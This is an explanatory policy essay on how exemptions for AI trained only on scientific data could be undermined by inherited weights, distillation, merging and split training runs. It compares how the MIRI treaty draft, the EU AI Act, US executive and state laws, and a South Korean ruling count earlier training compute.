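# Inherited weights and exemptions for AI trained only on scientific data: starting checkpoints, distillation and merging

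## What the exemption covers and how weights carry earlier training

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a ban, usually meant to be temporary, on training AI models above a stated size. Frontier models are the most capable of their day. Most proposals measure size by the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 3.2 by 0.7. A developer estimates how many FLOP a planned training run will take, and a run above the limit either needs permission or can't go ahead.

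Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for treaties of this kind and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants work on superintelligence halted. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

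Training compute serves as a proxy for ability because models trained with more of it tend to be able to do more, and because regulators can count it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered using tests of dangerous abilities as the trigger but rejected the idea, since a test can't cover a danger its designers never thought of. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but point out that no one can confidently predict this before training. They also concede that a fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year.

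In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting.

### Why a moratorium would spare scientific models

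Most people who want such limits don't want to stop drug design or protein research. An exemption for science would rest on the distinction between narrow and general AI, which Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of hard caps on computation. Narrow AI learns one task or a few, such as playing chess or recognising images, and its developers have to retrain it for anything else. General AI handles many unrelated tasks. Aguirre argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and that tools without this combination could still transform medicine and speed up scientific discovery. MIRI agrees, although its draft is strict. According to its *Summary* (2026), the draft's limits on research leave narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery unrestricted.

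A compute limit alone doesn't separate narrow models from general ones. This hardly matters for most scientific models, because they are small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models and found training compute between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP for the minority with an estimate. But the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft would have blocked Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genome model, which took 2.25×10^24 FLOP to train according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

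One way around this is a data-domain exemption, which frees a model from the limits if its training data come only from a listed field. A drafter might write, "These limits do not apply to a model trained only on data from the fields in Annex 1", and the annex would list fields such as protein sequences, genomes, crystal structures and weather measurements. The advantage is that an inspector can check the training files instead of having to predict what the model will be able to do. The exemption is based on the assumption that a model trained only on protein data can't have learned to write software or plan a fraud.

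The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined a class of models by their training data, though to scrutinize them more closely rather than exempt them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* recounts that the order set a special reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The general threshold was 10^26, a thousand times higher. The lower threshold was meant to address misuse, such as the design of a pathogen, which an exemption from a moratorium on general AI would not address. The Center for Health Security thinks that a very small number of biology models pose risks on a par with frontier systems. An exemption would also have to say "only" where the order says "primarily", because a data set that is 60 percent protein sequences and 40 percent web pages is arguably still primarily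 biological, and a model could learn a good deal from the web pages.

Even "only" leaves a hole, and to see it one needs to know what training changes.

### Weights, and where a run begins

A neural network is a large calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts. Large models have billions or trillions of them. Training consists of repeatedly showing the network examples, scoring its answers, and adjusting every weight slightly to improve the score. The trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights file and the code to run it has a model with the same abilities.

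A developer can start training from random weights, which produces a from-scratch model, or from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in its training. Someone else can continue training from a checkpoint, much as they could continue writing from a saved draft. The first long training run from random weights, usually on a very large data set, is called pre-training. Any training after that is called later training, or post-training. The most common kind is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised data set, for instance to turn a general protein model into one that predicts where drugs will bind.

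Starting from a checkpoint is normal practice. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 biology models were fine-tuned from an existing one, and 58 of those came from a single family of protein models called ESM-2. Developers do this because the earlier model has already learned patterns that carry over to the new task, so they don't have to train a model to learn them again. This carryover is also why the starting point matters to an exemption.

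Training can also pass from one model to another without a shared starting point. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For example, a small translation program might learn from a million sentences that a large one has translated. Synthetic data are training data that a model produced, rather than data that someone measured or wrote. In merging, the developer combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, often by averaging each number in one file with the matching number in the other, and may do no further training.

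A model's lineage is every model whose weights or outputs went into it, traced back to randomly initialized weights. A protein model fine-tuned from ESM-2 has ESM-2 in its lineage, and so does any student model trained on the fine-tuned model's outputs.

### A run is not a history

"Trained only on scientific data" describes a training run, but a model's abilities are stored in its weights, which may predate that run. If the run started from random weights and no other model generated its data, the run is the model's whole training history. Otherwise, the phrase can be true of the last run, yet an inspector could learn almost nothing from it about what the model gained from earlier runs.

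Compute limits have the same weakness. A FLOP count fairly represents a model's ability only if it covers all the training that produced that ability, but Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a threshold should count pre-training alone or later training as well. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists fine-tuning and the reuse of existing models, including distillation, among four techniques that let developers raise a model's ability while saving training compute, which may keep the model under a legal threshold. A data-domain exemption gives developers a second reason to use these techniques, because the last training run no longer has to be small as long as its data qualify.

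A law can avoid the problem by defining the systems it covers by their abilities. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, extends the definition of superintelligence to a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" broad human-level ability. This would cover a system whose ability is dormant in the weights and returns with a little extra training. But a regulator would then have to find out which abilities are dormant, and looking at training data was appealing because it avoided that work.

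### Four applicants and one general model

Suppose a developer has already trained a general model, G, on a broad mixture of text with 3×10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about the same figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Training G would take six years on the sixteen H100 chips described above. Suppose also that four developers now apply for an exemption and all declare that they trained on protein data only.

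Applicant A loaded G's weights and trained them on protein sequences for 5×10^22 FLOP, or about five weeks on the same sixteen chips. Applicant B started from random weights and also trained for 5×10^22 FLOP, but on protein records that G had generated, which took another 1×10^22 FLOP. Applicant C averaged the weights of A's finished model with those of a descendant of G tuned for chat. Applicant D started from random weights and trained only on measured data, meaning sequences that laboratories read from real organisms.

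A little algebra shows how G gets into A and C. Let each letter stand for a whole list of weights, and let p be the list of changes that the protein run made. Then

A = G + p.

The chat-tuned model is likewise G + c, where c is the list of changes from chat tuning. C is the average of the two:

C = ½(G + p) + ½(G + c) = G + ½p + ½c.

So if a weight in G is 0.80, and protein training moves it to 0.83 while chat tuning moves it to 0.78, that weight in C is 0.805. The sum still includes all of G, plus half of each set of changes. A and C may not be able to do everything G could, because p might undo some of it, and only testing can show how much survives. But A's protein run accounts for under 2 percent of the compute used to produce A's weights, and it is the only part declared for A.

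B's and D's weights are each random numbers plus the changes from that model's own training run. B's weights therefore contain nothing of G in this sense, and anything B has from G came through the protein records.

Here, a final-run declaration lists the data and compute of the last training run. The table shows what an inspector would learn from each declaration. The last column adds the training of every earlier model in the lineage.

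| Applicant | What the declaration shows | What it leaves out | Training compute with earlier models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Protein sequences, 5×10^22 FLOP | The run began from G's weights | 3.05×10^24 FLOP |
| B | Protein records, 5×10^22 FLOP | G wrote the records, at a cost of 1×10^22 FLOP | 3.06×10^24 FLOP |
| C | A's protein run, 5×10^22 FLOP | A's start from G, the averaging, the chat-tuned parent | 3.05×10^24 FLOP plus the chat tuning |
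| D | Protein sequences and the FLOP of D's run | The random start, and the fact that the data are measurements | The same as declared |

C averages two weight files, which takes about two operations per weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, that is about 2×10^11 FLOP, a negligible amount on this scale. Averaging also may not count as training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights by gradient-based or other search or learning methods, and plain averaging is hard to fit under that definition. C's most recent protein run is therefore A's, and C can submit A's paperwork.

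A fuller declaration would help somewhat. In its draft, for example, MIRI asks for the training code as well as the data and the FLOP estimate. A's code must contain a line that loads a checkpoint, so an inspector who reads it will learn that the run didn't start from random numbers. But the line gives only a file name, so the inspector still has to find out what went into the file. B's code would look the same as D's.

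### Final-run rules and lineage rules

The drafter has two broad options. The first is a final-run rule, under which the regulator looks only at the data and compute of the last training run, and all four applicants pass. This rule is cheap to administer, and a university laboratory could comply with a short form.

Under a lineage rule, the regulator also sets conditions on the models that the weights or training data came from. Aguirre's scheme for counting compute works this way, although it is meant for caps, not exemptions. A model's total includes the compute of any model it was fine-tuned or distilled from. This is why the last column of the table shows about 3×10^24 for A and B, sixty times their declared compute.

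A lineage rule can allow inheritance. Suppose a fifth developer fine-tunes ESM-2 on enzyme data. A rule requiring random starting weights would exclude this developer, along with about a fifth of the biology models in Epoch AI's survey. A rule requiring scientific data at every generation would admit the developer, because ESM-2 was trained on protein sequences, but would still exclude A, because G was trained on general text.

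Either version makes more work for D, who has done nothing the moratorium was meant to prevent. D's declaration looks just like A's, with a list of proteins and a FLOP count. That isn't evidence that the weights were random numbers when the run began or that no model wrote the sequences, and D would have to show both to get the exemption under a lineage rule.

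## How existing laws and treaty drafts count earlier training

Legislators and treaty drafters have already decided how much of a model's earlier training counts toward a limit. Anyone drafting an exemption for science will probably borrow their wording, although it was written for other purposes. Depending on which text is used, Applicant A's training comes to 5×10^22 or 3.05×10^24 FLOP.

### The MIRI draft counts each run separately

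The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 limits the compute used in each training run, but no article adds up the compute of successive runs. Article II lists pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as examples of training runs. Article IV bans any run above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

The ban on post-training starts lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The unusually wide definition of post-training covers every run after a model's pre-training, and any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues explain that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can prevent large changes to them.

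G took 3×10^24 FLOP, so under this treaty it would have to be a model from before the agreement. A's protein run on top of G is post-training, and its 5×10^22 FLOP is half of what Article IV allows. B and D started from random weights, so their runs count as pre-training, and each uses a twentieth of the 10^24 FLOP ceiling. The 10^22 FLOP used to generate B's protein records with G don't count, because running a finished model doesn't change its weights.

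The draft therefore treats A more strictly than D because G predates any agreement, not because G is a general model. Evo 2, the genome model, also predates any agreement, so a developer who continued its training only on genomes would face the same 10^23 cap as A. That cap is about 4 percent of the compute originally used to train Evo 2. A drafter who wants to separate scientific ancestors from general ones will need a different test.

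Counting each run separately also lets developers stay below the threshold by splitting up their training. A could divide its protein training into six runs of about 8×10^21 FLOP, each starting from the checkpoint saved by the previous one. Every run would then be below 10^22 FLOP, where Article IV requires neither a report nor approval. An inspector could argue that six runs with one purpose are a single run, but an explicit rule that consecutive runs on the same weights count as one would be safer.

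No article mentions distillation or the averaging of weights. The treaty's technical body could still restrict distillation, because every run above 10^22 FLOP must use only techniques on the body's approved list. If that list left out training on another model's outputs, B's run would be illegal at its present size. But the list applies only to training runs, and averaging probably isn't one, so the list wouldn't cover C's averaging.

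### Carve-outs by purpose

Article IV(4) is the closest thing in the draft to an exemption for science. The technical body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. A carve-out can allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

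These carve-outs depend on what people will do with the model. The paragraph has no condition on training data or starting weights, so the technical body would have to add one whenever it granted a carve-out. Otherwise, a carve-out for medical technology could cover A's 2×10^24 FLOP of training on top of G.

Article IV(4) also has a gap, because it refers to the 10^22 and 10^24 thresholds but not to the post-training threshold of 10^23. If A wants to extend its protein run to 2×10^23 FLOP, one could argue that the post-training ban still applies, since the paragraph doesn't lift it. One could also argue that the run has a presumption of approval because it lies between 10^22 and 10^24. The second reading would be strange, because Scher and colleagues introduced the lower limit to stop large changes to old models. Naming all three thresholds in the carve-out would remove the ambiguity.

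### The EU adds up the whole history, except for teachers

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market, but it doesn't ban training runs of any size. The duties increase when the "cumulative" computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because the Act then presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

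Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what "cumulative" includes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

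Providers generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute that produced any existing weights that a developer starts from, merges or averages. The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data aren't public, even if the developer discards some of them. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, because those data may be indistinguishable from other public data. In distillation, the compute that trained the parent model doesn't count either.

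This gives A a total of 3.05×10^24 FLOP, including G's training. B's total is 6×10^22 if the protein records are private. If someone has published them, it drops to 5×10^22, so B's developer could lower the count by posting the records online. Either way, B's total excludes G's training because G is a distillation parent, so it includes at most 2 percent of the compute behind B.

C is harder to count. Its parents are A, with 3.05×10^24 FLOP, and the chat-tuned model, with 3×10^24 plus the chat tuning. Adding them gives more than 6.05×10^24 FLOP, but this counts G's training twice. The guidelines don't settle whether a shared ancestor counts once or once for each parent. If a developer averaged four lightly tuned descendants of G, the total would be about 3×10^24 FLOP counting G once, or 1.2×10^25 counting it four times, which is over the threshold. Counting a shared ancestor once seems right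 to me as arithmetic, and an exemption should state that rule.

The Commission also accepts an error of up to 30 percent in a provider's estimate. For A, that allows an error of about 9×10^23 FLOP, eighteen times the compute used in the protein run, so an inspector who had only the total couldn't tell whether the protein run had taken place.

The threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes amendments to the Act that became applicable on 27 July 2026. It also lists guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026. That date may be an error, since the Commission published the existing guidelines on 18 July 2025, but a drafter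 should check for a revision before copying them.

### Whether a modified model is a new one

Suppose one company owns G and another trained A. The European Commission treats A's developer as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment.

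A third of G's compute is 10^24 FLOP. A's protein run used 1.7 percent as much compute as G, so A's developer would need a run more than twenty times as large to become the provider of a new model. C's averaging, at about 2×10^11 FLOP, is far below the threshold, although the Commission could still find that merging changed the model's capabilities significantly.

If G's own provider had trained A, the percentage wouldn't matter. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, emphasises that the test applies only to downstream developers, and that anything the original provider does after the large pre-training run is part of the same model. A would then count as a later stage of G, however long the protein run.

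If the original isn't a systemic-risk model, developers who don't know how much compute it took and can't estimate it compare their run with a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3×10^22. A's run is above that, so A's developer would have a provider's duties only if it didn't know G's training compute. This may be reasonable for the Commission's purposes, but it makes a developer's duties depend on what it knows about the original model.

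An exemption that borrows the one-third test should reverse it. The Commission uses the test to decide whether a modification is large enough to make a developer responsible for the resulting model, so a developer whose modification is a small percentage isn't responsible. For an exemption, a small percentage should count against the applicant, because nearly all the compute behind the model went into its ancestor. A drafter could say that a model keeps its ancestor's status unless the modification exceeds the one-third threshold. A would then be a general model, like G.

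Even that version has a weakness, because the Commission chose a third as a sign of significant change, and a model can change significantly while keeping most of its earlier abilities. A developer who trained G on proteins for more than 10^24 FLOP would pass even if the resulting model could still write software. The documentation would also be limited, because a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and its data. An inspector would have to get the rest from G's provider.

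### How the EU leaves out scientific models

Most scientific models fall outside the EU's rules on general-purpose models because of what they produce. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Computer code counts as language. The Commission includes language because, in its view, models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

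One of the examples, a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, isn't general-purpose because it can't write, speak or make pictures from text. Evidence about a model's abilities can also override the criterion in either direction. A speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of compute meets the criterion but is still too narrow to be general-purpose. A model that doesn't meet it can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

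D is below 10^23 FLOP and would probably be outside even if it were much larger, because the strings of letters it produces stand for amino acids. B looks the same as D. Its generated records don't add to the count here, because for this criterion the Commission counts only compute that directly updated the weights.

Under a criterion based on outputs, A's status depends on whether protein training has destroyed G's ability to write. If A can still hold a conversation, declaring that its last run used only proteins won't exempt it, which is an advantage over a rule about training data. But A's developer could restrict its output to the twenty amino-acid letters, and A would no longer generate language. Most of the weights would be unchanged, and anyone who had them could try to restore the language output. The criterion therefore needs to cover what a model can produce after a simple modification,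 as Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence does.

### American texts: sequence data, copies and students

Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since rescinded, is the nearest American precedent for a rule based on scientific data. It set a lower reporting threshold for biological sequence data (10^23 operations instead of 10^26). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, points out that the order left open whether fine-tuning counted and did not address distillation.

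A would have been below the threshold on either reading. If only the last run counts, A's data are biological but its compute is 5×10^22, half the special threshold. If the whole history counts, A's compute is 3.05×10^24, but over 98 percent of that went into training on general text, so the data are no longer primarily biological and the 10^26 threshold applies. A would exceed the special threshold only if a regulator took the data from the last run and the compute from the whole history. An exemption could have the same mismatch, so its description of the data and its count of the compute should cover the same period of training, and drafters should specify that period in the text.

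California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy of a covered model, as well as a copy that had been fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations, given other post-training modifications or combined with other software. A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have counted as a new covered model.

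G is far too small to be a covered model. If it had been trained with 3×10^26 operations and had cost enough to qualify, A would be a derivative because it is a fine-tuned copy, however small the fine-tuning. The definition of fine-tuning applied to derivatives as well as covered models, so the bill allowed for chains of derivatives. C would probably be a derivative too, as a copy with other modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos think the phrase about other modifications could have included distillation. I doubt the definition would have covered B, because each item in it requires a copy of the covered model, and B contains none of G's weights.

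California's legislature passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so A's total is 3.05×10^24, as in the EU. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. It applies only to foundation models, which it defines partly by their training on a broad data set, so it wouldn't cover a model like D at any size.

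New York's RAISE Act did cover students in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. B would fall far below that threshold, because the sixteen chips that could train it in five weeks cost about $500,000 to buy. The definition also required the student to have capabilities similar to the teacher's, and B's developer would surely argue that a protein model doesn't have them. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, so a drafter who wants to borrow the distillation clause should compare the June version with the amended one.

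### The 15 percent rule

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning toward a threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original model's training compute, whether in one run or several. The Commission's cut-off is higher, at one third. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent, so their rule would exempt most of it but still cover developers who retrain a model and call it fine-tuning.

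The figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's training compute to its loss, which is a measure of its error in predicting text. In the formula they use, from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The loss in those experiments has a standard deviation of about 1 percent, so a fall of about 2 percent is needed for 95 percent confidence that a model has improved. For the loss to fall to 0.98 of its earlier value, compute has to grow by a factor of

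0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15. By the same formula, the Commission's extra third would reduce the loss by about 4 percent, and A's extra 1.7 percent would reduce it by about 0.25 percent, too little to detect.

However, the formula is an unreliable basis for judging A because it describes the effect of training on more data of the same kind, and A's training switched from general text to proteins. A may have become much better at proteins and worse at English, and a formula for average error on text would not capture either change. Even for language models, the formula has exceptions. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that drastically improved one model's performance with only 0.1 to 1 percent of its original compute.

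More importantly, the rule determines only whether the new training counts. If a regulator applied it to A, the protein run would be too small to add. A's total would then be G's 3×10^24 FLOP if the regulator started from G's total, which is the right result for an exemption. If the regulator started from zero, A would have no countable training.

### The tenfold allowance for reuse

For distillation and similar techniques, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. A regulator could apply its rules to every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Alternatively, it could lower the threshold tenfold for students, on the grounds that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten.

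The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. Kickstarting, in which trained agents teach a new one, cut the number of training steps almost tenfold. Another technique for reusing trained agents cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it. Some of the other examples compare the sizes of teacher and student rather than their training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers didn't design these experiments to measure compute savings. None of the examples concerns a student trained on scientific records.

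The two remedies have opposite results for B. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, B falls under the rules because its teacher, G, is above the limit. The tenfold allowance lowers B's limit to 10^23 FLOP, but B used only half of that and still passes. A fixed tenfold allowance is too small when the teacher's training run is sixty times larger than the student's, as G's is.

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their paper, the AI Act didn't make clear whether a teacher model's training counted. The Commission has since decided in its guidelines that it doesn't, so adopting Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy in the EU would mean reversing that decision.

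### The count for each applicant

The table applies the main counting rules to the four applicants. For the executive order, it uses only the last run. All figures are in FLOP.

| Wording | Limit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^23 for post-training, 10^24 otherwise | 5×10^22 | 5×10^22 | Nothing for the averaging | 5×10^22 |
| EU cumulative count | 10^25 | 3.05×10^24 | 6×10^22, or 5×10^22 if the records are public | 3.05×10^24 plus chat tuning, or 6.05×10^24 plus chat tuning if G counts twice | 5×10^22 |
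| Executive Order 14110 | 10^23 for biological sequence data | 5×10^22 | 5×10^22 | 5×10^22, from A's run | 5×10^22 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | 3.05×10^24 | 5×10^22 | At least 3.05×10^24 | 5×10^22 |
| 15 percent rule and tenfold allowance | Any, but ten times lower for B | 3×10^24 | 5×10^22 | No rule for merging | 5×10^22 |

Every applicant is below the limit in the first four rows. Under the MIRI draft, they would need an exemption only if they wanted to train for longer, which means above 10^23 FLOP for A and above 10^24 FLOP for D. But a moratorium could combine MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP with the EU's way of counting. A and C would then be at three times the limit, while B and D would still be far below it.

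In every row, B and D differ by at most 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to generate the records. Adding up compute can reveal inherited weights, but it reveals a teacher model only if the sum includes the teacher's own training, as in Aguirre's scheme.

### A ministry that ruled on starting weights

South Korea's science ministry has judged starting weights directly, without converting them into compute, in a competition where the government supported companies building AI models that didn't depend on foreign ones. Entrants had to initialize and train their own weights. In January 2026 the ministry excluded Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, because its model contained encoders from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder turns an image or a sound into numbers that the rest of a model can process. Naver had frozen the encoders' weights,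 so its own training didn't change them.

Naver replied that it had chosen the encoders for compatibility and could replace them, and that it had developed the model's core, which does the reasoning, from scratch. The ministry decided this wasn't enough. Shortly before that decision, another entrant, Upstage, had to defend its Solar Open model against a claim that it was derived from a Chinese model.

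Frozen parts are a problem for any rule about training. Suppose D had attached a frozen part of G to read laboratory notes. D could truthfully declare that every weight it trained began as a random number. Under the MIRI draft, the frozen part would add nothing to the count, because no run optimised it. The EU's count would include it, because the Commission requires providers to add the compute used to produce any existing weights they integrate. The Korean requirement would exclude D altogether.

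The Korean requirement may be stricter than an exemption needs. The ministry wanted independence from foreign technology, so a borrowed encoder was a defect even if it could only process pictures. A moratorium targets general ability, and a small frozen encoder trained only on microscope images would add little of that. But the drafter needs to decide whether "starting weights" means only the weights the developer trained or all the weights in the finished model.

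## Checking the starting weights

Applicant A's method is already in use. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), the company's protein-design model, GPT-4b micro, started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, and then trained mostly on protein sequences. The rest of the data was biological text and three-dimensional protein structures written as tokens, the units a model reads and predicts, such as a fragment of a word or a single amino acid.

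An exemption for protein sequences alone would not cover GPT-4b micro, because it was also trained on text. If the annex also listed biological literature and protein structures, the last training run would qualify, and an inspector would have to find out how much of GPT-4o was left in the model.

### What GPT-4b micro gained from its start

OpenAI says it chose this starting point to use the existing knowledge of its GPT models. Much of the protein data came with context such as written descriptions, related sequences and lists of proteins that interact, so scientists can prompt the model for a protein with particular properties. A model that already reads English presumably learns to use the descriptions faster, but OpenAI doesn't say by how much.

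Scientists at Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing, used the model to redesign SOX2 and KLF4, two of the four proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. More than 30 percent of the SOX2 designs they screened outperformed the natural protein at switching on stem-cell markers, although the designs differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. The hit rate for KLF4 was nearly 50 percent. Hit rates in conventional screens are typically below 10 percent.

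No one can tell from these results how much GPT-4o contributed, because OpenAI doesn't compare GPT-4b micro with a model trained on the same data from random weights. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how many weights GPT-4b micro has, how many tokens it trained on, what share of them was text, or how engineers scaled GPT-4o down. It doesn't report how well the model writes, reasons or programs after the protein training. Outsiders can't find out for themselves because the model isn't broadly available. An applicant for an exemption would have to supply all of this information, along with the weights.

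### Other scientific models and their starts

Google and Yale took a similar approach with C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-weight model of individual cells. Azizi and Perozzi (2025) announced in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* that it builds on Gemma, Google's family of open general models. The van Dijk Lab still describes it as a language model in the *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*.

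The developers write each cell's measurements as a "cell sentence", a list of the cell's genes from most to least active, which a language model can read. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) used a smaller model of the same kind. That model's developers built it on Pythia-410m, a general language model, and trained it on more than 57 million human and mouse cells.

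By contrast, the genome model Evo 2 was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from more than 100,000 genomes, according to *From rules to foundation models*. Some single-cell models are also built without a language model. For example, *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) uses only human cells from a public atlas for pre-training.

Evo 1.5 falls between the two groups. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* introduced it by extending the pre-training of Evo 1 by 50 percent. Evo 1 had learned from the DNA of bacteria and other simple organisms. Evo 1.5's last training run didn't start from random weights, but it isn't descended from a general-purpose model.

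Few developers have built the same scientific model from both pre-trained and randomly initialized weights. One exception is InstructCell, a single-cell model that takes instructions in English. In *A Multi-Modal AI Copilot for Single-Cell Analysis with Instruction Following* (2025), its developers replaced the pre-trained language model inside it with a randomly initialized one. Performance dropped markedly on two classification tasks. On cell generation, it stayed about the same, and one measure improved slightly. According to the developers, the classification tasks depend on language ability, while a separate module does most of the cell generation.

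General pre-training also helped in a comparison of networks that classify images of cells. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a small pre-trained network reached 90.00 percent accuracy, while a much larger one that started from random weights reached 87.99 percent despite a longer training schedule. An applicant can therefore have a good scientific reason to start from a general checkpoint, and a regulator shouldn't treat that choice as a sign of evasion.

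### What protein training changes in a general model

Suppose A's developer has loaded G's weights and shows the model the beginning of a protein. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is high if the correct amino acid got a low probability. The training program then calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Finally, it updates every weight:

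new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

With a gradient of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.800005 after one step. Six thousand such steps would bring it to 0.83.

The formula has no term for English, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model for keeping its English. That ability gets worse only to the extent that weights used for English also affect the protein predictions.

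Some weights hardly affect the model's predictions on scientific data. In the last layer, each token has its own set of weights. The gradient for that set is proportional to the probability the model gave the token, or to that probability minus 1 if the token was correct. At first, the model might give the word "the" a 5 percent probability in the middle of a protein, so training lowers that probability. Once it has fallen to one in a million, the gradient is 50,000 times smaller. The output weights for English words therefore change mostly at the beginning of the run. They may still shrink slowly if the developer uses weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights toward zero.

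English and proteins share the inner layers, which keep changing throughout the run. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, used a very small network to work out what this does to stored facts. They represented the subject of each fact by a list of numbers, called a key:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e.

Here μ is a part that all keys share, e is a part specific to one fact, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much they share. When the network trains on new facts, its internal state for each old fact moves at a rate of approximately

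−α × (average error gradient on the new facts).

This rate is the same for every old fact because the specific parts of different keys are nearly perpendicular and their effects mostly cancel out. The old facts therefore shift together, which preserves the differences between them that hold the information.

An invented example shows why the model nevertheless seems to have forgotten them. Suppose that when G completes "The capital of France is", it scores Paris 5 and Rome 3. Protein training then adds 10 to the score of every amino acid, so the model answers with an amino acid. But Paris still scores 2 points higher than Rome, and removing the shift would restore the right answer.

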